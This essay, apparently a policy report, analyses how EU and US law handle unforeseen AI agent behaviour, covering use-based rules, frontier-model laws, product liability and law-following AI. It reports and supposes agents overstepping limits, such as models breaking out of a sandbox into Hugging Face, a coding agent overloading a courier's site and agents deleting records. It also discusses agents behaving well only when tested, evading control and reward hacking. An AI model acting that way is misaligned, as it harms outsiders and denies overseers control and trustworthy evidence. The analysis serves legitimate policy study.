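Two invented cases help show where use-based rules work. In the first, a hospital's emergency department uses software that reads nurses' notes and ranks arriving patients by urgency. Annex III lists emergency triage, so the system is high-risk. Its provider tests for differences by sex, age and ethnicity and finds nothing worrying. But the system underrates the urgency of patients who speak through an interpreter, because their notes tend to be shorter and short notes in the training records usually meant minor complaints.

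This barely shows in the average figures. Of 10,000 urgent patients a year, 400 use an interpreter. The system misses 60 of them (15%) and 480 of the other 9,600 (5%). Its overall miss rate is 5.4%, so a provider that expected 5% might see no reason to investigate.

The hospital still has several chances to discover the bias. A nurse can see that a patient is struggling to breathe and override the ranking. Staff can also check the rankings against which patients later needed intensive care. Meyers and colleagues explain that the hospital must share performance data and report serious incidents, and that the provider must use what it learns in its risk management.

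The 2026 amendment makes it easier to look for bias. In exceptional cases, providers and customers may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. The hospital does not have to use this permission, but the provider must look for bias.

If four independent checks each had a 50% chance of finding the problem, the probability that at least one would find it would be 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Real checks are less independent. The provider, an auditor and the hospital's analysts might all compare patients by sex, age and ethnicity, and none of them might think of interpreters.

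In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the health software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The regulated setting did not prevent this failure but made it measurable, because hospitals know which patients developed sepsis.

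### A coding agent that harms a stranger

In the other case, a furniture shop asks a general coding agent to show current delivery prices on its website. The agent finds a small courier firm that publishes its prices and writes a program that requests them thousands of times a minute. The requests take down the courier's booking system for a day. The shop's owner is pleased with the agent because the shop's website works perfectly.

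Software development is not a listed use, and the courier is not a customer of either the shop or the agent's provider. The table shows the position once the high-risk duties have started to apply.

| Chance to catch the problem | Triage system | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before sale | The provider must assess risks to patients | The high-risk rules require none |
| A person who might notice | A nurse sees the patient | The shop sees a working website |
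| Outcomes to compare with | The hospital has patients' later records | The courier has the evidence, but does not know about the agent |
| Reports | The provider and the hospital must report serious incidents | The provider has only a general duty to report suspected risks |
| Expertise | Medical regulators know the field | No sector regulator is responsible for coding agents |

If the agent runs on a model with systemic risk, the model's provider has duties too, but one courier's lost day is too small to count as systemic. Meyers and colleagues identify this kind of gap for incidents outside high-risk uses. They also find that agents fit neither of the Act's main categories and that much of the risk depends on how customers deploy them.

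Nobody foresaw either failure, but the triage system's is easier to catch because it harmed the hospital's own patients, in a field with records, professional staff and existing legal protections. The coding agent, like OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, harmed an outsider.

Even when AI is deployed for a listed use, it can cause harm outside that use. A more autonomous triage agent might reserve every free bed in neighbouring hospitals as a precaution. Patients left without a bed would not appear in the records of the hospital that used the agent.

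Lawmakers could classify software development as a high-risk use, but then the same duties would apply to a tool that tidies up a spreadsheet as to one that controls a company's servers. Regulating by use would lose most of its advantage, which is that it spares harmless products most of the burden.

### Institutions and resilience

The courier could have protected itself by limiting how many requests its system accepts from one visitor. The limit would have worked even if nobody had heard of coding agents.

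Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to get much more attention. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so making the models behave well can be only one of many defences. They also think institutions, the established ways of organising knowledge, work and government, provide stability but need serious reform. In medicine, for example, they would ask how to speed up drug testing, because slow clinical trials limit what AI can achieve.

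Wang and colleagues show how such a defence can work against biological weapons. An attacker needs an idea, biological data, living material, a laboratory and a way to spread the result. AI may make the early steps easier, but governments can still screen orders for dangerous material and license the people who handle it. A regulator should therefore check which of these barriers AI weakens, then strengthen the ones that remain.

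Resilience only partly answers the coding-agent case. An agent that attacks a computer meets few physical barriers. A courier firm with six employees would have to pay for defences against mistakes made by someone else's software, and it may not be able to afford good ones.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. If hospitals adopt new systems slowly, regulators have time to learn from early failures. But slow adoption does not protect against cases like OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, which did not depend on Hugging Face adopting anything.

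### Can a ban cover behaviour nobody intended?

A ban is the strongest use-based tool, because a company cannot satisfy it by documenting the risk and judging it acceptable. The newest bans began to apply on 2 December 2026 and cover "nudification" apps and other AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, compared with 3% under the rules for models. People can complain to the authorities or go to court. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent such apps from spreading. This is sensible because app stores are easy to find, even when an app's maker may be hard to find.

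Lawmakers wrote the ban on intimate images for a harm they already knew about. A document from the Council of the EU (2026) shows member states still commenting on Spain's proposal for the ban in February and March, when nudification apps were already widespread and their purpose was obvious. Intimate images that an AI system generates by accident are a harder test of regulating uses.

A shop's app that shows customers in new clothes might occasionally produce a realistic naked image from a photograph of someone in a pale swimsuit. The shop would not break the ban on use, which applies only when someone uses a system for the purpose of making such images. The recitals by the European Parliament and Council expressly exclude accidental generation.

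The app's maker, by contrast, can break the ban unintentionally, because the ban also covers foreseeable and reproducible images if the maker's safeguards are inadequate. The first victim might still be unprotected, because the maker could argue that nobody would have expected a swimsuit to cause this. That argument becomes much harder to make after the first complaint, and the maker would then need better safeguards, such as new training or a filter that checks each image before the customer sees it.

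The word "reproducible" may not cover rare failures. If the app makes a naked image once in 50,000 attempts, a tester who tries 1,000 times has about a 98% chance of seeing none. With five million attempts a month, the failure would still affect about 100 people. The Commission's draft guidelines on the bans are open for comment until 8 January 2027, and the final version could settle whether a failure like this counts.

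Lawmakers could use similar wording to forbid companies to supply an agent if breaking into other people's computers is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the safeguards are inadequate. After the incidents of 2026, providers of capable agents could hardly call the danger unforeseeable. The rule would be harder to apply than the ban on images, because a filter can recognise a naked body but may not be able to detect whether a server's owner has permitted a login.

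Such a rule would also no longer regulate AI by its application, since it would apply whatever the customer used the agent for. The same is partly true of the nudification ban. Wang and colleagues class a requirement to build filters into image generators as regulation of the technology, and cite it as a case where such regulation may be justified.

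## Would rules aimed at developers and capabilities do better?

Lawmakers can also put duties on whoever trains a powerful model, regardless of how customers later use it. The EU's rules for general-purpose models do this in part, but they depend on the model reaching the market. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply earlier, when a company begins training.

### Three state laws

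The three state laws share one "core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) all define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A company that trains or starts to train such a model is a "frontier developer".

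Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they look for dangerous capabilities, what they do about them, how they use outside evaluators and how they protect a model's weights. When they release a frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and penalties.

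| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Filing required to develop or operate a frontier model | None | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
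| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

According to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes this as a deliberate first step, meant to gather evidence for later regulation. That is a reasonable way to start when nobody can list the dangers in advance. But because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise little, or to make promises that are hard to break, such as testing for deception "where appropriate".

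Illinois tries to reduce this dependence on the developer's word by requiring an audit. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the developer. California and New York have no equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's original bill included an audit requirement, but lawmakers removed it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Even in Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and does not have to test the model, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass.

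The penalties are small. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue, whereas the EU's limit of 3% would be $15 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but only large ones face penalties for failing to do so.

### Do they cover models that nobody sells?

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If the internal research model that played the largest part took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, it was a frontier model under California law, whether or not OpenAI planned to sell it. That classification would not depend on Pistillo's argument about when an internal model counts as placed on the market.

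The framework must also address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Large developers must normally send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months. This is a clear advantage over the EU's rules.

The public will learn less, because the release report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others, and the summaries on internal use are confidential. Employees may therefore be the only people who can warn of a danger. California protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

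New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A model trained and tested in California might stay outside the law until it reached a computer in New York.

### Do they cover harm outside a declared use?

A developer must list a model's intended uses in its release report, but its other duties do not depend on them. The laws define catastrophic risk by what the model does and how much harm results. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

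- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers any victim, so it avoids the AI Act's difficulty with outsiders. The table applies the definition to the Hugging Face break-in and three invented cases.

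| Case | Is the conduct on the list? | Is the harm large enough? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| A recruitment agent rejects 60 applications unread | No | No |
| A coding agent overloads a courier's booking system | Possibly, as a cyberattack | No |
| An agent that manages hospital records deletes them by mistake, and 60 patients die | Unclear | Yes |

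The hospital case shows that even a very large accident may not fit the laws' definitions. Deleting records is not murder or theft, and an agent with permission to delete files has arguably neither attacked the hospital nor evaded anyone's control. The developer might still have to report the deaths, because the laws separately list "loss of control" that causes death or injury as a critical safety incident, though none of them defines the term.

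These laws offer no protection in the smaller cases. They also cover a catastrophic risk only if it is "foreseeable and material", so a developer can still argue, as it can under Article 9 of the AI Act, that nobody could have foreseen what its model did.

### Stronger proposals

The state laws mostly require disclosure. Some researchers want governments to be able to stop a model before it exists.

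In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues doubted that testing could establish the safety of highly capable agents that plan over long periods to achieve a goal. Such an agent might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, and a test realistic enough to fool the agent might give it a chance to do real damage. Cohen and colleagues therefore argued that governments should not let developers build these agents, and wanted strict controls on the resources needed to do so.

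Article 9 lets a provider sell an agent if the risks the provider can foresee are acceptable. This proposal would treat unforeseeable risks as a reason not to build the agent at all. That would protect people from unspecified behaviour without anyone having to predict it. It would also rule out agents that might have been useful and harmless, and regulators would have to decide which agents are too capable before anyone had built one.

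*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes limiting how independently an agent acts, however intelligent it is. The paper divides agency into three parts: how rigidly the agent sticks to its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking anyone, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. Simple statistical tools called linear probes would estimate each part from the model's internal activity, and a "slider" from −1 to 1 would turn it up or down. Regulators could require tests, set limits for particular fields and fix a ceiling that no agent may exceed.

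This comes closer to what went wrong in 2026 than a list of uses does. A less persistent model might have given up when it found that the sandbox had no internet access, and a less independent recruitment agent might have asked the manager for more time. But skipping 60 applications takes very little persistence, and an agent that gives up easily might do it more often. Boddy and Joseph have so far only proposed the sliders, and they acknowledge that the approach needs testing across fields and types of agent. They also suggest using the AI Act's risk categories to guide the limits for each field, so their system would still depend partly on what an agent is for.

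Britain has mostly regulated AI at the point of use, through existing regulators. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recommends adding a flexible regulator that would oversee the most advanced AI development using broad principles. Such a regulator could respond to a new kind of behaviour without waiting for a new statute, but developers would find it harder to know in advance what it expected.

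The most detailed recent plan from industry is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It proposes US legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and independent evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

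Evaluators inside a company could examine a model that nobody outside can use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give such evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Before the July test, an evaluator with such access at OpenAI could have asked what would happen if the sandbox failed.

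Using a power to block training requires more foresight. The EU's AI Office can at least test a finished model, but a government deciding whether to allow a training run would have to judge a model that does not yet exist, based on tests of earlier models and the developer's plans.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already questioned whether the AI industry should regulate itself, in response to an earlier essay by Amodei, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Anthropic does have a conflict of interest. This is a stronger objection to voluntary promises than to compulsory outside tests, which would bind Anthropic too, but it is a good reason for someone else to decide what the tests measure.

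### Laws can reward the wrong thing too

All these rules need something an official can check. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, compares the problem of writing such rules to the one engineers face when they train a model, as with OpenAI's boat-racing agent. Like engineers, lawmakers have a purpose that is hard to measure, such as preventing dangerous AI, so they write a rule about a proxy. "Governance misspecification" occurs when the proxy fails to serve the purpose.

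The article illustrates this with the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's famous rule, "no vehicles in the park". If the purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the rule is overinclusive, because it also bans electric cars. If the purpose is to prevent loud music, the rule is underinclusive, because people can still bring loudspeakers. An imperfect proxy can still be useful. "Speed limit 55" is easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", although some people drive dangerously at 50 miles per hour.

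The AI Act's "intended purpose" is also a proxy, and it works fairly well for exam scorers but badly for general coding agents. Computing power avoids that problem but can become outdated as a measure, as US export controls on supercomputers showed in the 1990s. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as one that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept improving, so it raised the limit repeatedly, to 85 billion in 2000, more than 400 times the original. By then, engineers could link many ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, but the controls kept the same kind of measure until 2006.

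A threshold on the computing power used to train AI can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to exceed the threshold, including some whose models are no longer especially capable. As training methods improve, other companies can build more capable models without reaching it. For example, according to the article, training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy cost $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

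### Does 10²⁶ still identify the most capable models?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures in December 2026 that cast doubt on the states' threshold. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

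All three state laws count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an existing model. A figure for pre-training alone would therefore be weak evidence that those models fall outside the laws, as these invented models show.

| Model | Pre-training | Later training | Total | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
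| A | 7 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| B | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| C, which learned from a much larger model's outputs | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | No, unless the larger model's training counts |

Kaplan's figure appears to include the later training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic clarified this on social media. If the figure also includes the training of any earlier model that Anthropic built on, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under the three laws. All three models in the table would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

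Anthropic may still be a frontier developer. A reply to backslashN points out that "most" is consistent with the largest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations, and one such model is enough to qualify. But the main duties concern a developer's frontier models. Anthropic would not have to publish a release report for a model below the threshold, and California and Illinois only encourage developers to report incidents involving such a model.

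Kaplan's statement about computing power concerns released models, so it also does not show whether the states' rules on internal use apply to Anthropic's unreleased ones. Kaplan's charts include three of these, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The newest, from November, is markedly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

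Model C shows another gap. An earlier version of New York's law covered some models trained on a larger model's outputs, even if their own training took much less computing power. According to a guide in the National Law Review, that provision applied to companies above the revenue threshold. The amended law has no such provision, so a company could train a very capable small model this way without having any duties under the law for that model.

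### Would another measure work better?

Developers can estimate computing power before training starts, which is a major advantage of using it as a legal threshold. California's Department of Technology reviews the definition of a frontier model each year, and must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify it. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to pass any change. California could instead let an authority designate dangerous models that fall below the threshold, as the European Commission can.

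*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends frequent reviews, quick updates and a clear statement of each rule's purpose. Governments can act quickly when they want to. In October 2023, after Nvidia had adapted its chips to stay within export limits, the US government announced new limits that took effect in less than a week, though the original limits had by then been in place for a year.

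OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but notes that pre-training loss is unaffected by reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That would be unfortunate, because models can also learn to reward hack at that stage.

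Regulators could test models directly for dangerous abilities. This would avoid some of these problems, but a developer could not know its duties before training. The regulator would also need tests that keep up with the models.

### What these rules cost

The state laws put very little burden on harmless uses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law does not cover companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them. The maker of a holiday-photo sorter has no duties under the law, even if it uses the most powerful model available. A large developer has to write the framework and reports, but it can spread the cost over all its customers.

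Stronger rules would also delay useful applications. If a government blocks a training run because the model might carry out cyberattacks, hospitals and scientists have to wait for the model too. Use-based rules can restrict a dangerous application and leave the others alone. The delay may be well justified when the harm could kill thousands of people, but blocking a model would be a poor way to protect job applicants from an agent that skips their applications.

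Developers would still supply much of the evidence. Under the state laws, they choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Outside testing would help if the testers could see internal models and did not depend on the developer for their income.

The science of evaluation is also immature. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR tested how long a task the company's Claude Mythos Preview model could complete. The result was "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. A law that imposed extra duties on models that could complete 40-hour tasks could not have relied on that test, because it could not measure performance on tasks that long.

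## Can liability, or legal duties built into the AI, cover the rest?

A government that cannot list every dangerous use or ability in advance could make companies pay for whatever harm their AI systems cause. It could also require them to build agents that obey the law even in situations nobody has foreseen. Liability is the more developed idea, and new EU rules on liability for defective products apply from 9 December 2026.

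### Why fault is hard to prove

Someone who wants compensation for an accident usually has to show that another person was careless and that the carelessness caused the damage. The court asks what a careful person in the defendant's position would have foreseen and prevented. If nobody could have foreseen what an AI agent would do, it is hard to call anyone careless for letting it happen.

The courier firm whose booking system went down for a day would have this problem. The furniture shop only asked its coding agent for up-to-date delivery prices. The agent's provider had never heard of the courier, and the developer of the underlying model knew even less about the situation. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that such a developer generally cannot be liable for risks that arise solely from how someone else applies its model, except in a few cases, such as when it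 fails to warn of known limitations.

The courier might still win. After the tests of 2026, a court could decide that a careful provider would expect some excessive behaviour and would limit how many requests its agent can send. But the courier would first have to find out whose agent it was.

Employers are often liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employer was not careless, and some scholars would extend this rule to AI agents. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI* that the rule applies only when the employee has committed a wrong, so a court would need some way to call an agent's conduct wrongful.

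*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal to treat an AI's conduct as unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the average for all people and AI systems doing the same thing. If the average were 2 accidents in 10,000 jobs and one agent caused 5 in 10,000, its conduct would count as unreasonable even if its maker had not foreseen the accidents. This could work for common accidents, but there may be too few rare ones to compare.

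### Liability without fault

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), requires manufacturers to compensate people for certain kinds of harm from defective products, even if the manufacturers took every reasonable precaution. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs older products.

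The new directive expressly includes software, even if customers only use it over the internet, and its recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public can rightly expect. The maker's stated purpose still matters, because courts consider how the maker presents the product and how people will foreseeably use it. But according to the recitals, a maker cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects", and the directive forbids makers to exclude liability by contract. Careful documentation might keep an office agent out of the AI Act's high-risk tier, but it would not free the maker from liability if the agent were unsafe.

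Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Under the EU recitals, a company is therefore responsible for harm from "unexpected behaviour" if it designed the product so that such behaviour could develop. Few passages in EU law deal with unspecified behaviour so directly. If the product learned the dangerous behaviour before release, the ordinary test is enough, because it was already defective when sold.

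A company that retrains someone else's model can become a manufacturer too. Hacker and Holweg argue that any company that substantially modifies a model should count as one, and that the same test should decide who becomes a model provider under the AI Act. Their test considers both the computing power used and any new or increased risks. It could therefore cover a company that makes a model dangerous by retraining it on a few thousand examples, which the Commission's one-third rule would not cover.

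### How a victim proves the defect

Suppose a family asks an agent to free up space on a laptop, and the agent deletes ten years of photographs. The family must prove that the agent was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They have no access to the agent's training records and could not interpret them anyway.

If the family shows that its claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

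- the maker fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that protects against this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

If technical complexity still makes the case too difficult to prove, the family need only show that a defect was likely, without having to explain how the agent works. The maker can try to rebut each of these presumptions, for example by arguing that the agent did free up space, as the family had asked.

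The presumption about safety rules connects liability to the AI Act. Once the high-risk duties apply, a victim could invoke the presumption by pointing to a missing log or a skipped test. The maker of a general coding agent has few such duties, so it helps victims less when an agent falls outside the high-risk tier.

### Does the "undiscoverable defect" defence excuse unforeseen behaviour?

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence probably does not cover every case in which a company's agent does something nobody expected, although it seems to.

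The defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, whatever the company itself knew. This is stricter than the draft standard for Article 9 of the AI Act, which might not require a provider to consider research that is still experimental. The maker of the laptop agent could not rely on the defence if researchers had already published a way to find the problem.

The maker must also show that nobody could have discovered the *defect*, not just that nobody could have predicted which family would lose its photographs. Suppose the agent deletes files without checking them in one task out of 1,000. The maker would have about a 26% chance of seeing this at least once in 300 realistic test runs, and about a 95% chance in 3,000. A maker that stopped at 300 could hardly argue that the defect was scientifically impossible to discover.

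If the maker runs and updates an agent, the relevant period probably continues after the sale, because the directive refers to the time when the product was "within the manufacturer's control", and being able to supply updates counts as control. The maker also cannot argue that a defect arose after the sale if it came from software the maker still controlled. After the first family complains, the maker would find it much harder to use the defence against the next.

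The defence is strongest for behaviour that no known test would reveal. For example, an agent might delete files carelessly only when it concludes that nobody is testing it. If researchers had no reliable way to hide a test from the agent, the maker could plausibly argue that the defect was undiscoverable. Even if another laboratory had found the problem and kept it secret, that knowledge would probably not count as "accessible". The first victims of a new kind of failure could then go without compensation, despite the recital about unexpected behaviour, because a recital cannot override the defence in Article 11.

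Member states can remove this defence. They may keep existing laws that exclude it if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, so the full list of countries doing so may not be clear until after that date. They may also introduce new exclusions for specific categories of product, if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. A country could try to introduce one for AI agents, but it would have to wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion.

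### Who is left without compensation?

The defence matters only if the directive covers the harm, and often it does not. Only individuals, not companies, can claim. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not exclusively for professional use, and loss of data not used professionally.

| Case | Compensation under the directive if the product is defective |
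|---|---|
| An agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes, for material losses such as the cost of recovering them; for distress, only if national law allows it |
| An agent deletes a hospital's records, and patients suffer injuries | Yes for the patients, but not for the hospital's data |
| A coding agent stops a courier firm from taking bookings for a day | No, because the claimant is a company and lost business alone does not count |
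| A recruitment agent rejects 60 applications unread | No, because neither a financial loss nor discrimination is enough by itself |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | No, because Hugging Face is a company |

A developer also has a complete defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This could protect a company whose unreleased model injures someone after escaping from a test. The victims can still sue under national law, but they will often have to prove fault.

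The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. The incidents of 2026 revived the idea. In an October interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute named Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss among the members of the European Parliament who see gaps in the law. According to Uuk, they say that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies' experiments cause harm.

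There is a good case for a new liability law, because the AI Act lets regulators fine a company like OpenAI, but a fine does not compensate a courier for lost bookings. The new law would have to cover losses to businesses and harm caused during testing. If it only made carelessness easier to prove, it would still not help victims of behaviour that even a careful company could not have foreseen.

### When paying is not enough

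Liability also gives companies a financial reason to look for dangers that no regulator has listed. But a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm with €20 million in assets sells an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing €1 billion of damage. The expected damage is €1 million a year, but the firm's expected loss is only €20,000.

A safeguard that halves the risk would prevent €500,000 of expected damage a year but save the firm only €10,000. If it costs €100,000, the firm has no financial reason to buy it, even though society would benefit. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues give this as one reason not to rely on liability alone. They add that victims may struggle to detect what an agent did or prove that it caused the harm.

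Compulsory insurance would help victims get paid. It would make agents safer only if insurers could estimate the risk and charge careless firms more, or help them improve. O'Keefe and colleagues note in their workshop report that cyber insurance does not seem to have improved security practices much. Insurers also rely on accidents happening mostly at different times. If thousands of agents use the same model and fail at the same time, insurers could face all the claims at once.

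Faroldi wants the Commission to study mandatory insurance, compensation schemes for particular sectors, and "backstop" liability for developers, which could give victims someone to claim from when nobody else can pay. These would be useful because the Product Liability Directive allows, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies. But money cannot bring back a dead patient or make a published medical history private again, so liability protects people from such harms only if it leads companies to prevent them.

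### Agents that obey the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues want developers to prevent harm by building "law-following" agents, which refuse illegal orders and do not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and break the law when this helps the user and they can get away with it.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a proposal to place legal duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights or making them legal persons. The proposal builds on ordinary agency law, under which someone who acts for an employer still has an independent duty to obey the law.

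Current models can read laws in ordinary language, so programmers would not have to translate every statute into code. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues care most about the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and would not require agents to obey every minor rule perfectly. They also care most about agents that do government work, where official immunities make lawsuits a weak deterrent. In such settings, they would require an agent to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before deployment.

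Liability or built-in legal duties could cover some of the behaviour that other rules miss. The ban on breaking into computers applies whatever task an agent is doing and whoever owns the computer, so an agent that obeyed it would not have broken into Hugging Face's computers. A duty to take reasonable care is broader because it covers acts that no lawmaker has described.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, suggest that AI agents could borrow more from law than its rules. An agent could use judges' methods to interpret vague instructions, or follow principles from the law on how agents should serve the people they represent. Those principles sometimes require a human agent to ask for clarification. If the recruitment agent had learned to do this, it might have told the manager on Thursday that it could not read all 400 applications by Friday.

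Still, much harmful behaviour is legal. Rejecting an application unread may break no law. Kolt and colleagues therefore describe legal compliance as only a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI. They also note that acts that are harmless when people do them can become harmful at an AI's speed or scale. For example, a law written for people may barely cover looking up a courier's prices thousands of times a minute.

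It may be unclear which country's law an agent should follow. If the shop is in France, the courier in Belgium and the server in Ireland, somebody has to decide in advance how the agent should choose. Perfect obedience to the law can also be undesirable, as with a self-driving car that never exceeds the speed limit, even on the way to hospital in an emergency.

### Can an agent learn to obey?

Faroldi, who rejects product-style risk assessment for general agents, points out that the law governs people by giving them duties and holding them accountable, not by listing their intended purpose and foreseeable misuses. According to Faroldi, this works because people can respond to reasons, even though others cannot fully predict their behaviour or see their motives. Faroldi argues that sufficiently general AI agents are also unpredictable and opaque, and that they would respond to reasons "if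 properly designed".

Faroldi admits that agents meeting that condition would be technically demanding to build, because they would have to treat legal norms as reasons for action rather than as drawbacks to weigh against gains. Success would also be hard to confirm, because the agents are opaque and one that accepts a rule can behave the same in every test as one that merely complies with it.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues likewise warn that agents will not reliably follow the law by default, even if their developers train them to. The workshop report mentions that OpenAI's older o3 model earned several A+ grades in law school exams, but a model that knows the law well enough to pass an exam on fraud can still claim to have done work it has not done.

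Training can reward lawbreaking by accident. Suppose an agent gains 1 extra point by taking an illegal shortcut but loses 5 points if the grader notices, which happens one time in ten. On average, the shortcut gains 1 − (0.1 × 5) = 0.5 points, so training encourages it. If the grader noticed violations often enough, the shortcut would lose points on average, but the agent might then learn to avoid only the violations that graders notice. As in the CoinRun example, an agent that has learned to obey the law and one that has learned not to get caught can earn the same reward throughout training and behave differently afterwards.

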